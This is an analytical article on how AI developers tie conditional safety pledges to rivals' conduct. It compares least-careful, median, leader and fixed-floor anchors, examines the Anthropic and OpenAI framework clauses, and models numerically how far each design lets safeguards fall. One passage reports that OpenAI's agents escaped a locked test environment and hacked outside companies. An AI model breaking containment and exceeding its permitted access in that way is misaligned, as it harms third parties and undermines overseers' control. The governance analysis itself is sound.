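# Anchoring conditional AI safety commitments to a floor, the median or the leader

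## What does it mean to anchor a safety pledge to what rivals do?

A conditional safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer that depends on what other AI developers do. Developers here are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and are often called frontier developers. Such a company may promise to protect its models as well as its best competitor does, or reserve the right to relax its protections if a competitor neglects its own. The level of care the promise refers to is its anchor.

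Developers usually make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring, delay before training or release, and security for the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary documents but have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

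A typical framework has an if-then form. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models with this ability, the company promises to use filters, continually search for ways around them, control access, and tighten security. These safeguards take staff and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model.

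### Why a firm hesitates to promise alone

A firm pays for the safeguards it installs, but much of the benefit goes to other people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares safety to a stable climate, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped preserve it. Companies can therefore free-ride on one another's safety spending, and the industry as a whole spends too little.

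Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose five developers are each considering a safeguard that costs 10 units. Each firm that adopts it reduces the expected losses of all five, including its own, from accidents, scandals and emergency regulation by 4 units each. A firm that adopts alone pays 10 and saves 4. If all five adopt, each pays 10 and saves 20, so they all prefer this to having no safeguards. But if four have adopted, the fifth gains 16 by holding out and only 10, after costs, by joining. Whatever the others do, a firm is 6 units better off holding out.

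Economists call this a collective action problem, and its two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the idea to AI companies, describing a "race to the bottom on safety" in which each firm invests less in responsible development to gain speed, and safety falls below the level the firms themselves would prefer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers described a similar problem when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic had argued a month earlier that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026).

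*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change a firm's incentives. In the example above, a firm whose own safeguard brings it more than 10 units in customers, recruits or avoided lawsuits will adopt it without waiting for its rivals. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives recruitment as an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

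Firms also sometimes slow down on their own. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares nonetheless rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence about how much losing a lead hurts a company, but it does count against the view that investors always punish restraint. However, in *We Must Pace the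 Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has the company take only one step unilaterally, which is to let outside evaluators work inside it. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress wait for coordination with others.

A conditional pledge is an attempt to escape the trap without a regulator. In the five-firm example, suppose four firms have credibly promised to keep the safeguard only as long as everyone does. If the fifth holds out, the arrangement collapses and that firm gets nothing, whereas joining would give it a net 10, so cooperating is now its better choice. But the pledge also allows failure to spread, because one firm that holds out for any reason releases the other four.

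### Does the least careful developer set the level?

Arguments for tying safeguards to rivals often rest on the idea that the least careful developer sets the level of safety for everyone. If five companies offer equally capable models and four of them refuse to help with a pathogen, an attacker turns to the fifth, and the four refusals achieve little. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this weakest-link rule with two other ways in which individual contributions can combine into a public good. If n members contribute x₁, …, xₙ, the amount that everyone enjoys may be the sum, x₁ + … + xₙ, which economists had traditionally assumed; the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ), as with a dike that is only as good as its lowest stretch; or the largest, max(x₁, …, xₙ), the best-shot rule, as when one laboratory's vaccine serves the whole world.

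The weakest-link rule is an assumption when applied to AI, and it fits some harms better than others. It fits misuse and the theft of model weights because an attacker can choose the easiest target, provided the careless firm's model is about as capable as the rest and within the attacker's reach. It fits accidents poorly. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Better containment at OpenAI would have lowered that risk whatever its rivals were doing. Accident risks also add up across firms. If each of five developers runs an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, and it falls to 8.7% if a single firm halves its own risk. For a third group of problems,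 the most careful firm may matter most. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

A developer that accepts the weakest-link rule will tend to judge its models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from other firms' models. If a rival already sells an unguarded model of equal ability, the marginal risk of selling another looks small. This reasoning can be sound for one firm and still mislead an industry, since each of five firms can judge the risk it adds negligible even when the total is large.

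In its policy, Anthropic makes a related but separate argument about who leads the field. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the company writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true even when each firm adds its own share of harm, but it depends on how far the careful firm would fall behind.

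### Four anchors

Suppose a developer ranks its rivals by how carefully they protect their models. It can tie its pledge to the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, or ignore the ranking.

| Anchor | Sample pledge |
|---|---|
| Least careful rival | "We will match the safeguards of our least careful rival." |
| Median | "We will match the safeguards of the rival in the middle of the field." |
| Most careful firm | "We will match the safeguards of our most careful rival." |
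| Absolute floor | "We will keep these safeguards on every model, whatever our rivals do." |

Only the first three are conditional. People sometimes use "floor" for the lowest level that any rival keeps, but that level changes when the rival changes its practices, while an absolute floor stays where the firm set it.

Ranking companies by overall safety is a simplification. A company may lead the industry in securing its model weights but trail it in filtering misuse, so a workable pledge has to compare safeguards of the same kind or explain how it weighs one kind against another.

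### The parts of a pledge

A usable promise needs more than an anchor. A fuller one might read, "If we have strong evidence that every rival with a model as capable as ours holds it back for at least 30 days of testing, we will do the same."

The reference group is the set of rivals whose conduct counts, which here means every rival with an equally capable model. Who is in the group can matter as much as the choice of anchor. A careless newcomer lowers the group's minimum level of care but not its maximum, so a firm that pledges to match its least careful rival has to decide whether to include, for instance, a Chinese developer of freely downloadable models. The firm must also exclude itself, because otherwise the least careful company in the industry would only have to match its own conduct and could keep the pledge without changing anything.

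The word "every" sets the anchor in this pledge. The duty begins only when the last rival reaches 30 days, which ties it to the least careful rival. Changing "every rival" to "at least half of the rivals" would make the anchor roughly the median, and changing it to "any rival" would commit the firm to following the most careful one.

The pledge also sets a standard of proof, in this case "strong evidence". A demanding standard makes a downward clause, which lets a firm weaken its safeguards because of what rivals do, harder to invoke. In an upward clause, which requires the firm to strengthen its safeguards in response to rivals, the same standard works against safety because the duty doesn't apply while rivals' conduct is hard to establish.

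The meaning of "match the least careful rival" also depends on the clause's direction. Suppose a developer tests each new model for 60 days before release, and its three rivals test theirs for 20, 50 and 80 days. A downward clause lets the developer cut its testing to 20 days. An upward clause requires at least 20 days, so the developer already complies. If all three rivals move to 90 days, the downward clause has no effect, but the upward clause requires the developer to go from 60 days to 90. A single careless rival is therefore enough to loosen the developer's commitment under a downward clause, or to keep an upward clause from tightening it.

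Let d be the level of safeguards that the firm keeps by default and a the level at the anchor. A downward clause lets the firm go as low as min(d, a). An upward clause requires at least max(d, a). If rivals' conduct were perfectly visible, a firm with a high default and a downward clause could end up at the same level as a firm with a low default and an upward clause. With the anchor at 40 days, a default of 60 may fall to 40 and a default of 20 must rise to 40. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, both firms stay at their defaults, one at 60 days and the other at 20. Williams and Freund describe a shift of this kind at Anthropic, from an earlier policy with a high level that it could lower if competitors were lax to a 2026 policy with a lower level that rises if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

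### Two tests for a design

A good design has to resist ratcheting down, where one firm's weakening permits others to weaken and nothing brings the level back up. Suppose three developers each delay releasing their models for 60 days, and each has a clause that lets it shorten the delay to match its least careful rival. One runs short of money and cuts its delay to 20 days, so the other two use their clauses to do the same. Later the first firm recovers and returns to 60. Neither of the others has to follow, because each still has the other as a rival at 20 days.

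A design also has to be affordable for the firm that adopts it. The firm must pay for staff and computing power, and it loses sales and ground to competitors that carry on. A developer that promises to match its most careful rival also faces uncertainty, because its spending depends on what that rival does. Affordability affects safety too, because an expensive promise tempts a company to avoid triggering it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had crossed a higher danger threshold would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to make that finding. Williams and Freund list that incentive among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

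## Which anchors do developers' policies use today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have terms about competitors in their safety frameworks, but they use different anchors. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, as long as it stays more careful than that rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right with fewer limits in 2024, then replaced it in February 2026 with promises to raise its safeguards under certain conditions. This comparison leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, so it cannot show which anchor is most common.

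### Anthropic's exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy originally made few allowances for competitors. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scheme loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. More dangerous models had higher levels and needed stronger safeguards. The company committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them.

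Anthropic could move a model down a level if the world's defences improved, for instance against biological attacks, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it could not count information from other companies' language models, because doing so could lead to a race to the bottom.

The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. This downward clause had a very demanding trigger, which a competitor that merely skimped on safeguards would not have met. It also had no real anchor, because the bad actor's conduct triggered the exception but did not determine how far Anthropic could loosen its restrictions.

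In October 2024, a footnote to the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced a much broader exception. If a rival passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own marginal risk would be small. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal in 2023 to take competitors' models into account.

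Anthropic's footnote set the anchor at the least careful rival, because a single developer was enough to trigger it. Anthropic could act before that developer passed the threshold, and the footnote set no standard of evidence for judging that the developer was about to. The footnote also set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards, so, read literally, it would have let Anthropic become less careful than the rival it was reacting to.

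In exchange, Anthropic committed to acknowledging the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to investing significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It also attached the footnote to the rule requiring board approval of policy changes, which suggests that lowering the safeguards would have required a board decision.

The exception mattered because the normal rules were strict. ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic had been unable to provide either these safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute for a model that needed them, it would have had to withdraw the model and, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Lowering the required safeguards would have let the company avoid this.

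Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the company rewrote the document, still had the same wording. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many people had thought its promise to pause was binding.

### How the default flipped

Since version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a shift from a high default that Anthropic could lower to a low one that it may have to raise.

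Security against foreign governments is a good example. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. This requirement applied by default unless Anthropic invoked the footnote. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, instead recommends security of roughly this strength to the industry. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and its defences against misuse, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. These measures are substantial, but they do not include a promise to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

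Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite did not weaken any safeguard Anthropic already had. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. That is an absolute floor, though Williams and Freund call the unconditional commitments "relatively modest". The reversal therefore mainly affects safeguards that Anthropic has yet to build.

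### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's conditional promises are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which describes three scenarios. Two of them concern only "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic defines narrowly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

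The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This standard is fixed regardless of rivals' safeguards, much like an absolute floor, but it applies only while the company is ahead.

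Anthropic can leave this scenario more easily than it can enter it. The duty to delay begins only with clear evidence that nobody else is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A credible rumour about a competitor's progress might therefore be enough to end a delay.

The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will have one soon, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then meet or exceed these competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can judge that posture, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does.

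This is an upward clause, and because of the word "all", its trigger depends on the least careful rival. The policy does not specify what level of care Anthropic must match once the clause applies. If three rivals pass the bar and one is far more careful than the others, matching "these competitors" could mean matching the best, the worst, or something in between. Because the comparison is between overall postures, Anthropic could also trail a rival on one safeguard and make up for it on another.

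The "General upleveling" scenario covers a single competitor with a better safeguard. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that the competitor's measure reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than its own equivalent does, and if it can introduce the measure at comparable or lower effort or cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match or beat the competitor, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment to do so. The anchor here is the most careful firm on each safeguard. The scenario has no "highly capable" condition, so it could apply to today's models.

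The cost condition protects Anthropic less than it might seem to, because it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, not with what either firm can easily afford. If a richer rival spends $500 million on a new security system and Anthropic could build one for the same amount, the condition is met. The softer duty keeps the promise affordable, since Anthropic only has to make an effort and can keep releasing models in the meantime. Williams and Freund think the commitment is valuable because it supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to copy it.

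### Between the scenarios

The two promises that involve delay do not cover every case. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to building a highly capable model, and only two of the rivals can make a strong case that theirs is safe. Anthropic is not in the lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise applies. The same is true if the third rival is careful but secretive, because Anthropic then lacks strong evidence about its safety measures. Only the general effort to match better safeguards and the company's unconditional plan still apply.

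A close race with one careless or secretive competitor is plausible, and it may be the case in which pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public revision log that it clarified this point in April, after readers found the original wording unclear. The clarification confirms that the company is free to pause but adds no duty to do so.

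Anthropic can also change when the promises apply without editing the appendix, so readers who follow only the appendix would miss such a change. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research, which is also the threshold that makes a model "highly capable". Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The two promises to delay would then not apply unless a model could replace the company's whole research staff. The company presents the revision as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define, and there is no sign that it aimed to weaken the competitor terms.

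### Rivals' risks as a reason to go ahead

The footnote about lowering safeguards is gone, but Anthropic can still cite other firms' conduct as a reason to take a risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report explaining whether its models' benefits justify their dangers, and it may argue there that the models' marginal risk is low.

If Anthropic does so while the absolute risk from the industry's models is high, it must meet extra requirements. In its report, it has to compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, have to approve the report. The chief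 executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide.

The old footnote let Anthropic lower a listed requirement. Now the company decides to proceed despite a risk that it openly describes as high. The effect on safety could be much the same, because in both cases a careless rival makes it easier to justify a dangerous model. Williams and Freund observe that using the old footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The company has the same incentive when it writes a risk report. Approval by the board and the trust offers some protection, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

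In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models secure them against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Firms inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, so more careful rivals would make it reasonable to do less on security. Most conditional pledges rest on the opposite assumption, that a firm should take more care when its rivals do, or less when they don't. But more security can make sense when rivals are careless or hostile, because they may themselves be the threat.

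### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three groups of dangerous abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger and the "Critical" threshold when it creates an unprecedented one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

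Section 4.3 deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in the same area of capability, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
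- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless competitor could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI says it promised to stay more protective "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

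OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards, with the anchor set just above the careless rival's level. If OpenAI tested a type of model for 60 days and a rival tested its equivalent for 20, OpenAI could cut its testing to 21 days but not to 20, because it promises to stay more protective than the rival. Compared with Anthropic's 2024 footnote, the clause requires firmer proof, applies only after the rival has acted, and limits how far safeguards can fall. It also applies only to the area of risk where the rival was careless, so a rival's careless handling of a hacking tool would not let OpenAI relax its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic's footnote was more demanding in one respect, since it came with a promise to press the government for regulation.

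These limits are weakest when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard then counts as "more protective". OpenAI must still judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, but that is also easier to conclude when a dangerous, unguarded model is already available. In that case, the level of protection depends mainly on OpenAI's own judgement and on how the public reacts to its announcement.

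In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI (2025) referred only to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. This wording is broader, but it would be difficult to confirm rigorously how another company protects a model it has not released.

OpenAI also considers rivals in a less visible way. Before a model's release, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells the group to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence about how those companies safeguard them. The framework does not explain how this should affect the group's assessment. If the group judged weaker safeguards sufficient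 because rivals had already raised the baseline risk, the decision would resemble an adjustment under section 4.3, but that section's public acknowledgement and promise to stay more protective would not apply.

OpenAI does not consider rivals' models when it decides whether its own model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It measures how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's newer model can affect only the safeguards that OpenAI then requires. Under a similar policy in 2024, Anthropic measured the danger from such weapons against the online resources of 2023 but could lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

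### How critics reacted

The clause drew immediate criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, predicted a race to the bottom and took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone".

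Neither critic, as Goldman and Kahn quote them, addresses the conditions. The promise to stay more protective differs from merely matching the worst competitor, and OpenAI could not use the clause quietly without breaking its own policy. But Marcus's main point still holds, because once OpenAI invokes the clause, the limit on its safeguards depends on what another company does, and the standard OpenAI originally thought necessary no longer binds it.

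### Whether OpenAI's clause is still in force

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it released the new document. Under the new document's rules for accepting risk, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and the rules make no exception for careless competitors. A reduction under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework would presumably have to satisfy these rules too, so the clause has a limit that does not depend on what rivals do. However, OpenAI largely decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

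In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By August 2026 it had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, without making either step conditional on its rivals. The company also said that it needed to go beyond its existing approach and would develop the framework further. But when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. The clause on marginal risk was evidently still in force, and it now mattered for the most dangerous class of model.

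### Copying without a clause

Developers also follow one another when no clause requires it. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. This influence can weaken policies as well as improve them. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced with it.

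### The terms side by side

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses the industry median as an anchor. The table lists Anthropic's terms by the year it introduced them, followed by OpenAI's. "Down" includes terms that can justify a riskier release as well as weaker safeguards.

| Developer | Term | Reference group | Anchor | Trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | A reckless bad actor | None | Imminent global catastrophe | Down |
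| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Footnote on lowering safeguards | Any other frontier developer | Least careful rival, with no lower limit | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Down |
| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 protections | None | Absolute floor | A model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Fixed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors that might soon have a highly capable model | Fixed standard, while the lead lasts | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Up, with delay if needed |
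| Anthropic, 2026 | Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will | Least careful rival for the trigger; unclear for the level | Strong evidence that all of them can show risk is contained | Up, with delay if needed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | General upleveling | Any competitor | Most careful firm, for each safeguard | Strong evidence of a better safeguard at comparable cost | Up, with no duty to delay |
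| Anthropic, 2026 | Marginal-risk argument in risk reports | Relevant competitors | Risk from other firms' models | High absolute risk across the industry | Down |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Section 4.3 on marginal risk | Any other frontier developer | Just above the careless rival | Confirmed High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Down |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Review of baseline risk | Other firms' released models above the thresholds | Risk from other firms' models | Any decision on whether safeguards are sufficient | Not specified |

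## How far does each anchor let the industry slide, and at what cost?

Applying every design to the same hypothetical industry shows how far each one lets safeguards fall. Suppose five developers, A to E, protect their AI systems at levels of 90, 70, 60, 50 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each level is the firm's default, which it keeps until a clause about competitors changes what it may or must do.

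In each round, every firm looks at the levels from the previous round, works out its anchor and sets its own level. All five firms have signed the same clause, and each weakens its commitment as far and as soon as the clause permits, so the results show the lowest levels each design allows. Real firms may be more restrained, but laboratory games give some reason for pessimism. Cooper and colleagues report in *Why Paris Did Not Solve the Climate Dilemma* that when people repeatedly contribute to a common pot, contributions usually start with some ambition and shrink as participants see others holding back.

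Write xᵢ for firm i's level, dᵢ for its default and aᵢ for the level at its anchor. Under a downward clause, its level in the next round is

xᵢ(next) = min(dᵢ, aᵢ).

A firm whose default is already below its anchor stays where it is. The downward designs differ only in how they define aᵢ.

### Falling to the least careful rival

If the anchor is the least careful rival, aᵢ is the smallest level among the other four firms. For A, B, C and D that is E's 20, so all four drop to 20 in the first round. E's least careful rival is D at 50, but E's default is lower, so E stays at 20.

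OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than the careless rival adds a margin. With a margin of 5 points, aᵢ is the smallest rival level plus 5, and the firms end up at 25, 25, 25, 25 and 20. The margin would have to be 30 points to keep the top four at 50, but OpenAI doesn't specify its size.

If E runs short of money and falls to 10, the other four follow it to 10 under the plain rule, or to 15 with the 5-point margin. Even if B, C and D chose to stay at 70, 60 and 50, A could still go down to E's level.

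### Falling to the median

The median of all five levels is C's 60. A and B fall to 60, while C, D and E stay where they are because they are already at or below it. The levels are then 60, 60, 60, 50 and 20. The median is still 60, so the slide stops after one round.

The result changes if each firm leaves itself out of the count. It then has four rivals, and the median of four numbers is usually taken as the average of the middle two. A's rivals are at 70, 60, 50 and 20, so its anchor is 55, and so is B's. C's anchor is 60, so it stays at its current level. The levels are now 55, 55, 60, 50 and 20. This lowers the anchors again, because the middle two of A's rivals are now at 55 and 50. A may therefore fall to 52.5, and so may B and C. In each later round, the three firms close half of the remaining distance to D, reaching 51.25, then about 50.6, then about 50.3. The industry drifts towards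 50, 50, 50, 50 and 20.

A different convention would prevent the drift. Mathematicians face the same ambiguity when they model people who adopt the median opinion of their contacts. *Convergence Analysis of Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics with Prejudice* (2024) resolves it by using whichever median is closest to the person's current opinion. Under that convention, A could fall only to 60, the upper of its two middle values, and the industry would stop at 60, 60, 60, 50 and 20. *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2022) points out that people in such models only adopt opinions that somebody in the group held at the start, so in-between levels such as 52.5 never arise. For A, B and C, the rule for taking the median of an even number of values makes a difference of 10 points of safeguards.

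The median is harder to drag down than the minimum because it falls below a given level only when more than half of the firms do. E can fall from 20 to 10, or even to 0, without moving the median, because E was already in the lower half. But if A fell from 90 to 0, the median would fall from 60 to 50, because three firms would then be below 60. If A and B both fell to 0, the median would be 20. It would reach 0 only if three of the five firms fell to 0.

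Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be wildly wrong without dragging the result anywhere at all. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, according to Davies and Gather (2005). *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves that the j-th smallest of n numbers has a breakdown point of

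min(j − 1, n − j) / n.

With five firms, the breakdown point is 0 for the minimum and the maximum, and 2/5 for the median. The median is more fragile if each firm leaves itself out, because each of the two middle values among its four rivals has a breakdown point of 1/4. If D and E both fell to 0, the median of all five firms would still keep A, B and C at 60, but the averaged median of rivals would let them drift to 0.

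Counting a firm's own level in the median creates a different weakness, because the firm can lower the median it has pledged to match. Once A, B and C are all at 60, A could cut its level to 55, and the median of all five would then be 55 as well. The slide stops at 60 only if firms must use the median from before they moved, so this kind of pledge needs a dated survey of the industry.

### Rising to the leader, or keeping a floor

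An upward clause requires a firm's level to be at least max(d, a), the higher of its default d and its anchor a. If the anchor is the most careful rival, a is the highest level among the other four firms. B, C, D and E must therefore all rise to A's 90. A's most careful rival is at 70, so A stays at its default of 90, and all five firms are at 90 after one round.

One firm controls this outcome, just as E controlled the slide. If A moved to 100, everyone else would have to follow. If A then broke its promise and went back to 90, the others would have to stay at 100, because each would still have three rivals there. This is also a ratchet, but it works upwards, and a rich leader could use it to impose costs on smaller competitors.

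With an absolute floor of 60, a firm promises only that xᵢ ≥ 60. If all five firms signed, D and E would have to rise to 60, while A and B could fall to 60 without breaking the promise. If only A signed, it would have to stay at 60 or above, and the other firms would be unconstrained.

The table shows where the industry ends up under each design, first with E at 20 and then after E falls to 10. For the floor design, the table assumes that firms above 60 come down to the floor. In the last two rows, E can reach 10 only by breaking its promise.

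| Clause, signed by all five firms | Level the clause refers to | Result with E at 20 | Result after E falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to the least careful rival | Lowest rival level | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Stay 5 above the least careful rival | Lowest rival level + 5 | 25, 25, 25, 25, 20 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 10 |
| Fall to the median of one's rivals | Average of the two middle rival levels | 50, 50, 50, 50, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 |
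| Fall to the median of all five | Third-highest level | 60, 60, 60, 50, 20 | 60, 60, 60, 50, 10 |
| Keep a floor of 60 | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 10 |
| Rise to the most careful rival | Highest rival level | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 10 |

E's fall pulls other firms down only in the first two rows. The order of the rows is less certain, because it depends partly on the starting levels. With five firms, the averaged median of rivals always lets commitments fall to the second-lowest default. If D had started at 22 instead of 50, that rule would have let A, B and C drift to 22, which is below the 25 that the 5-point margin guarantees them.

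How much these differences matter depends on how the firms' safeguards combine. Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest level counts, and it is 20 in all four downward designs, the same as before anyone signed. By that rule, the firms that weakened their safeguards would have done no harm, which is the argument from marginal risk in its simplest form.

If the levels add up instead, the four designs produce very different totals. The total starts at 290 and falls to 250 with the median of all five, 220 with the median of rivals, 120 with the 5-point margin and 100 with the plain least-careful rule. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that some risks add up this way. Accidents such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice or assisting a suicide attempt probably increase with the number of users, so a firm that lowers its safeguards adds to these accidents even if a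 rival was careless first.

### When pledges refer only to one another

These results depend on the firms' defaults. Suppose each firm has no default and promises only to match its least careful rival. If all five are at 80, each is keeping its promise, and the same is true if all are at 20 or 0. Any common level satisfies the promises, so they don't determine which level the industry gets. Promises to match the median or the most careful rival are circular in the same way.

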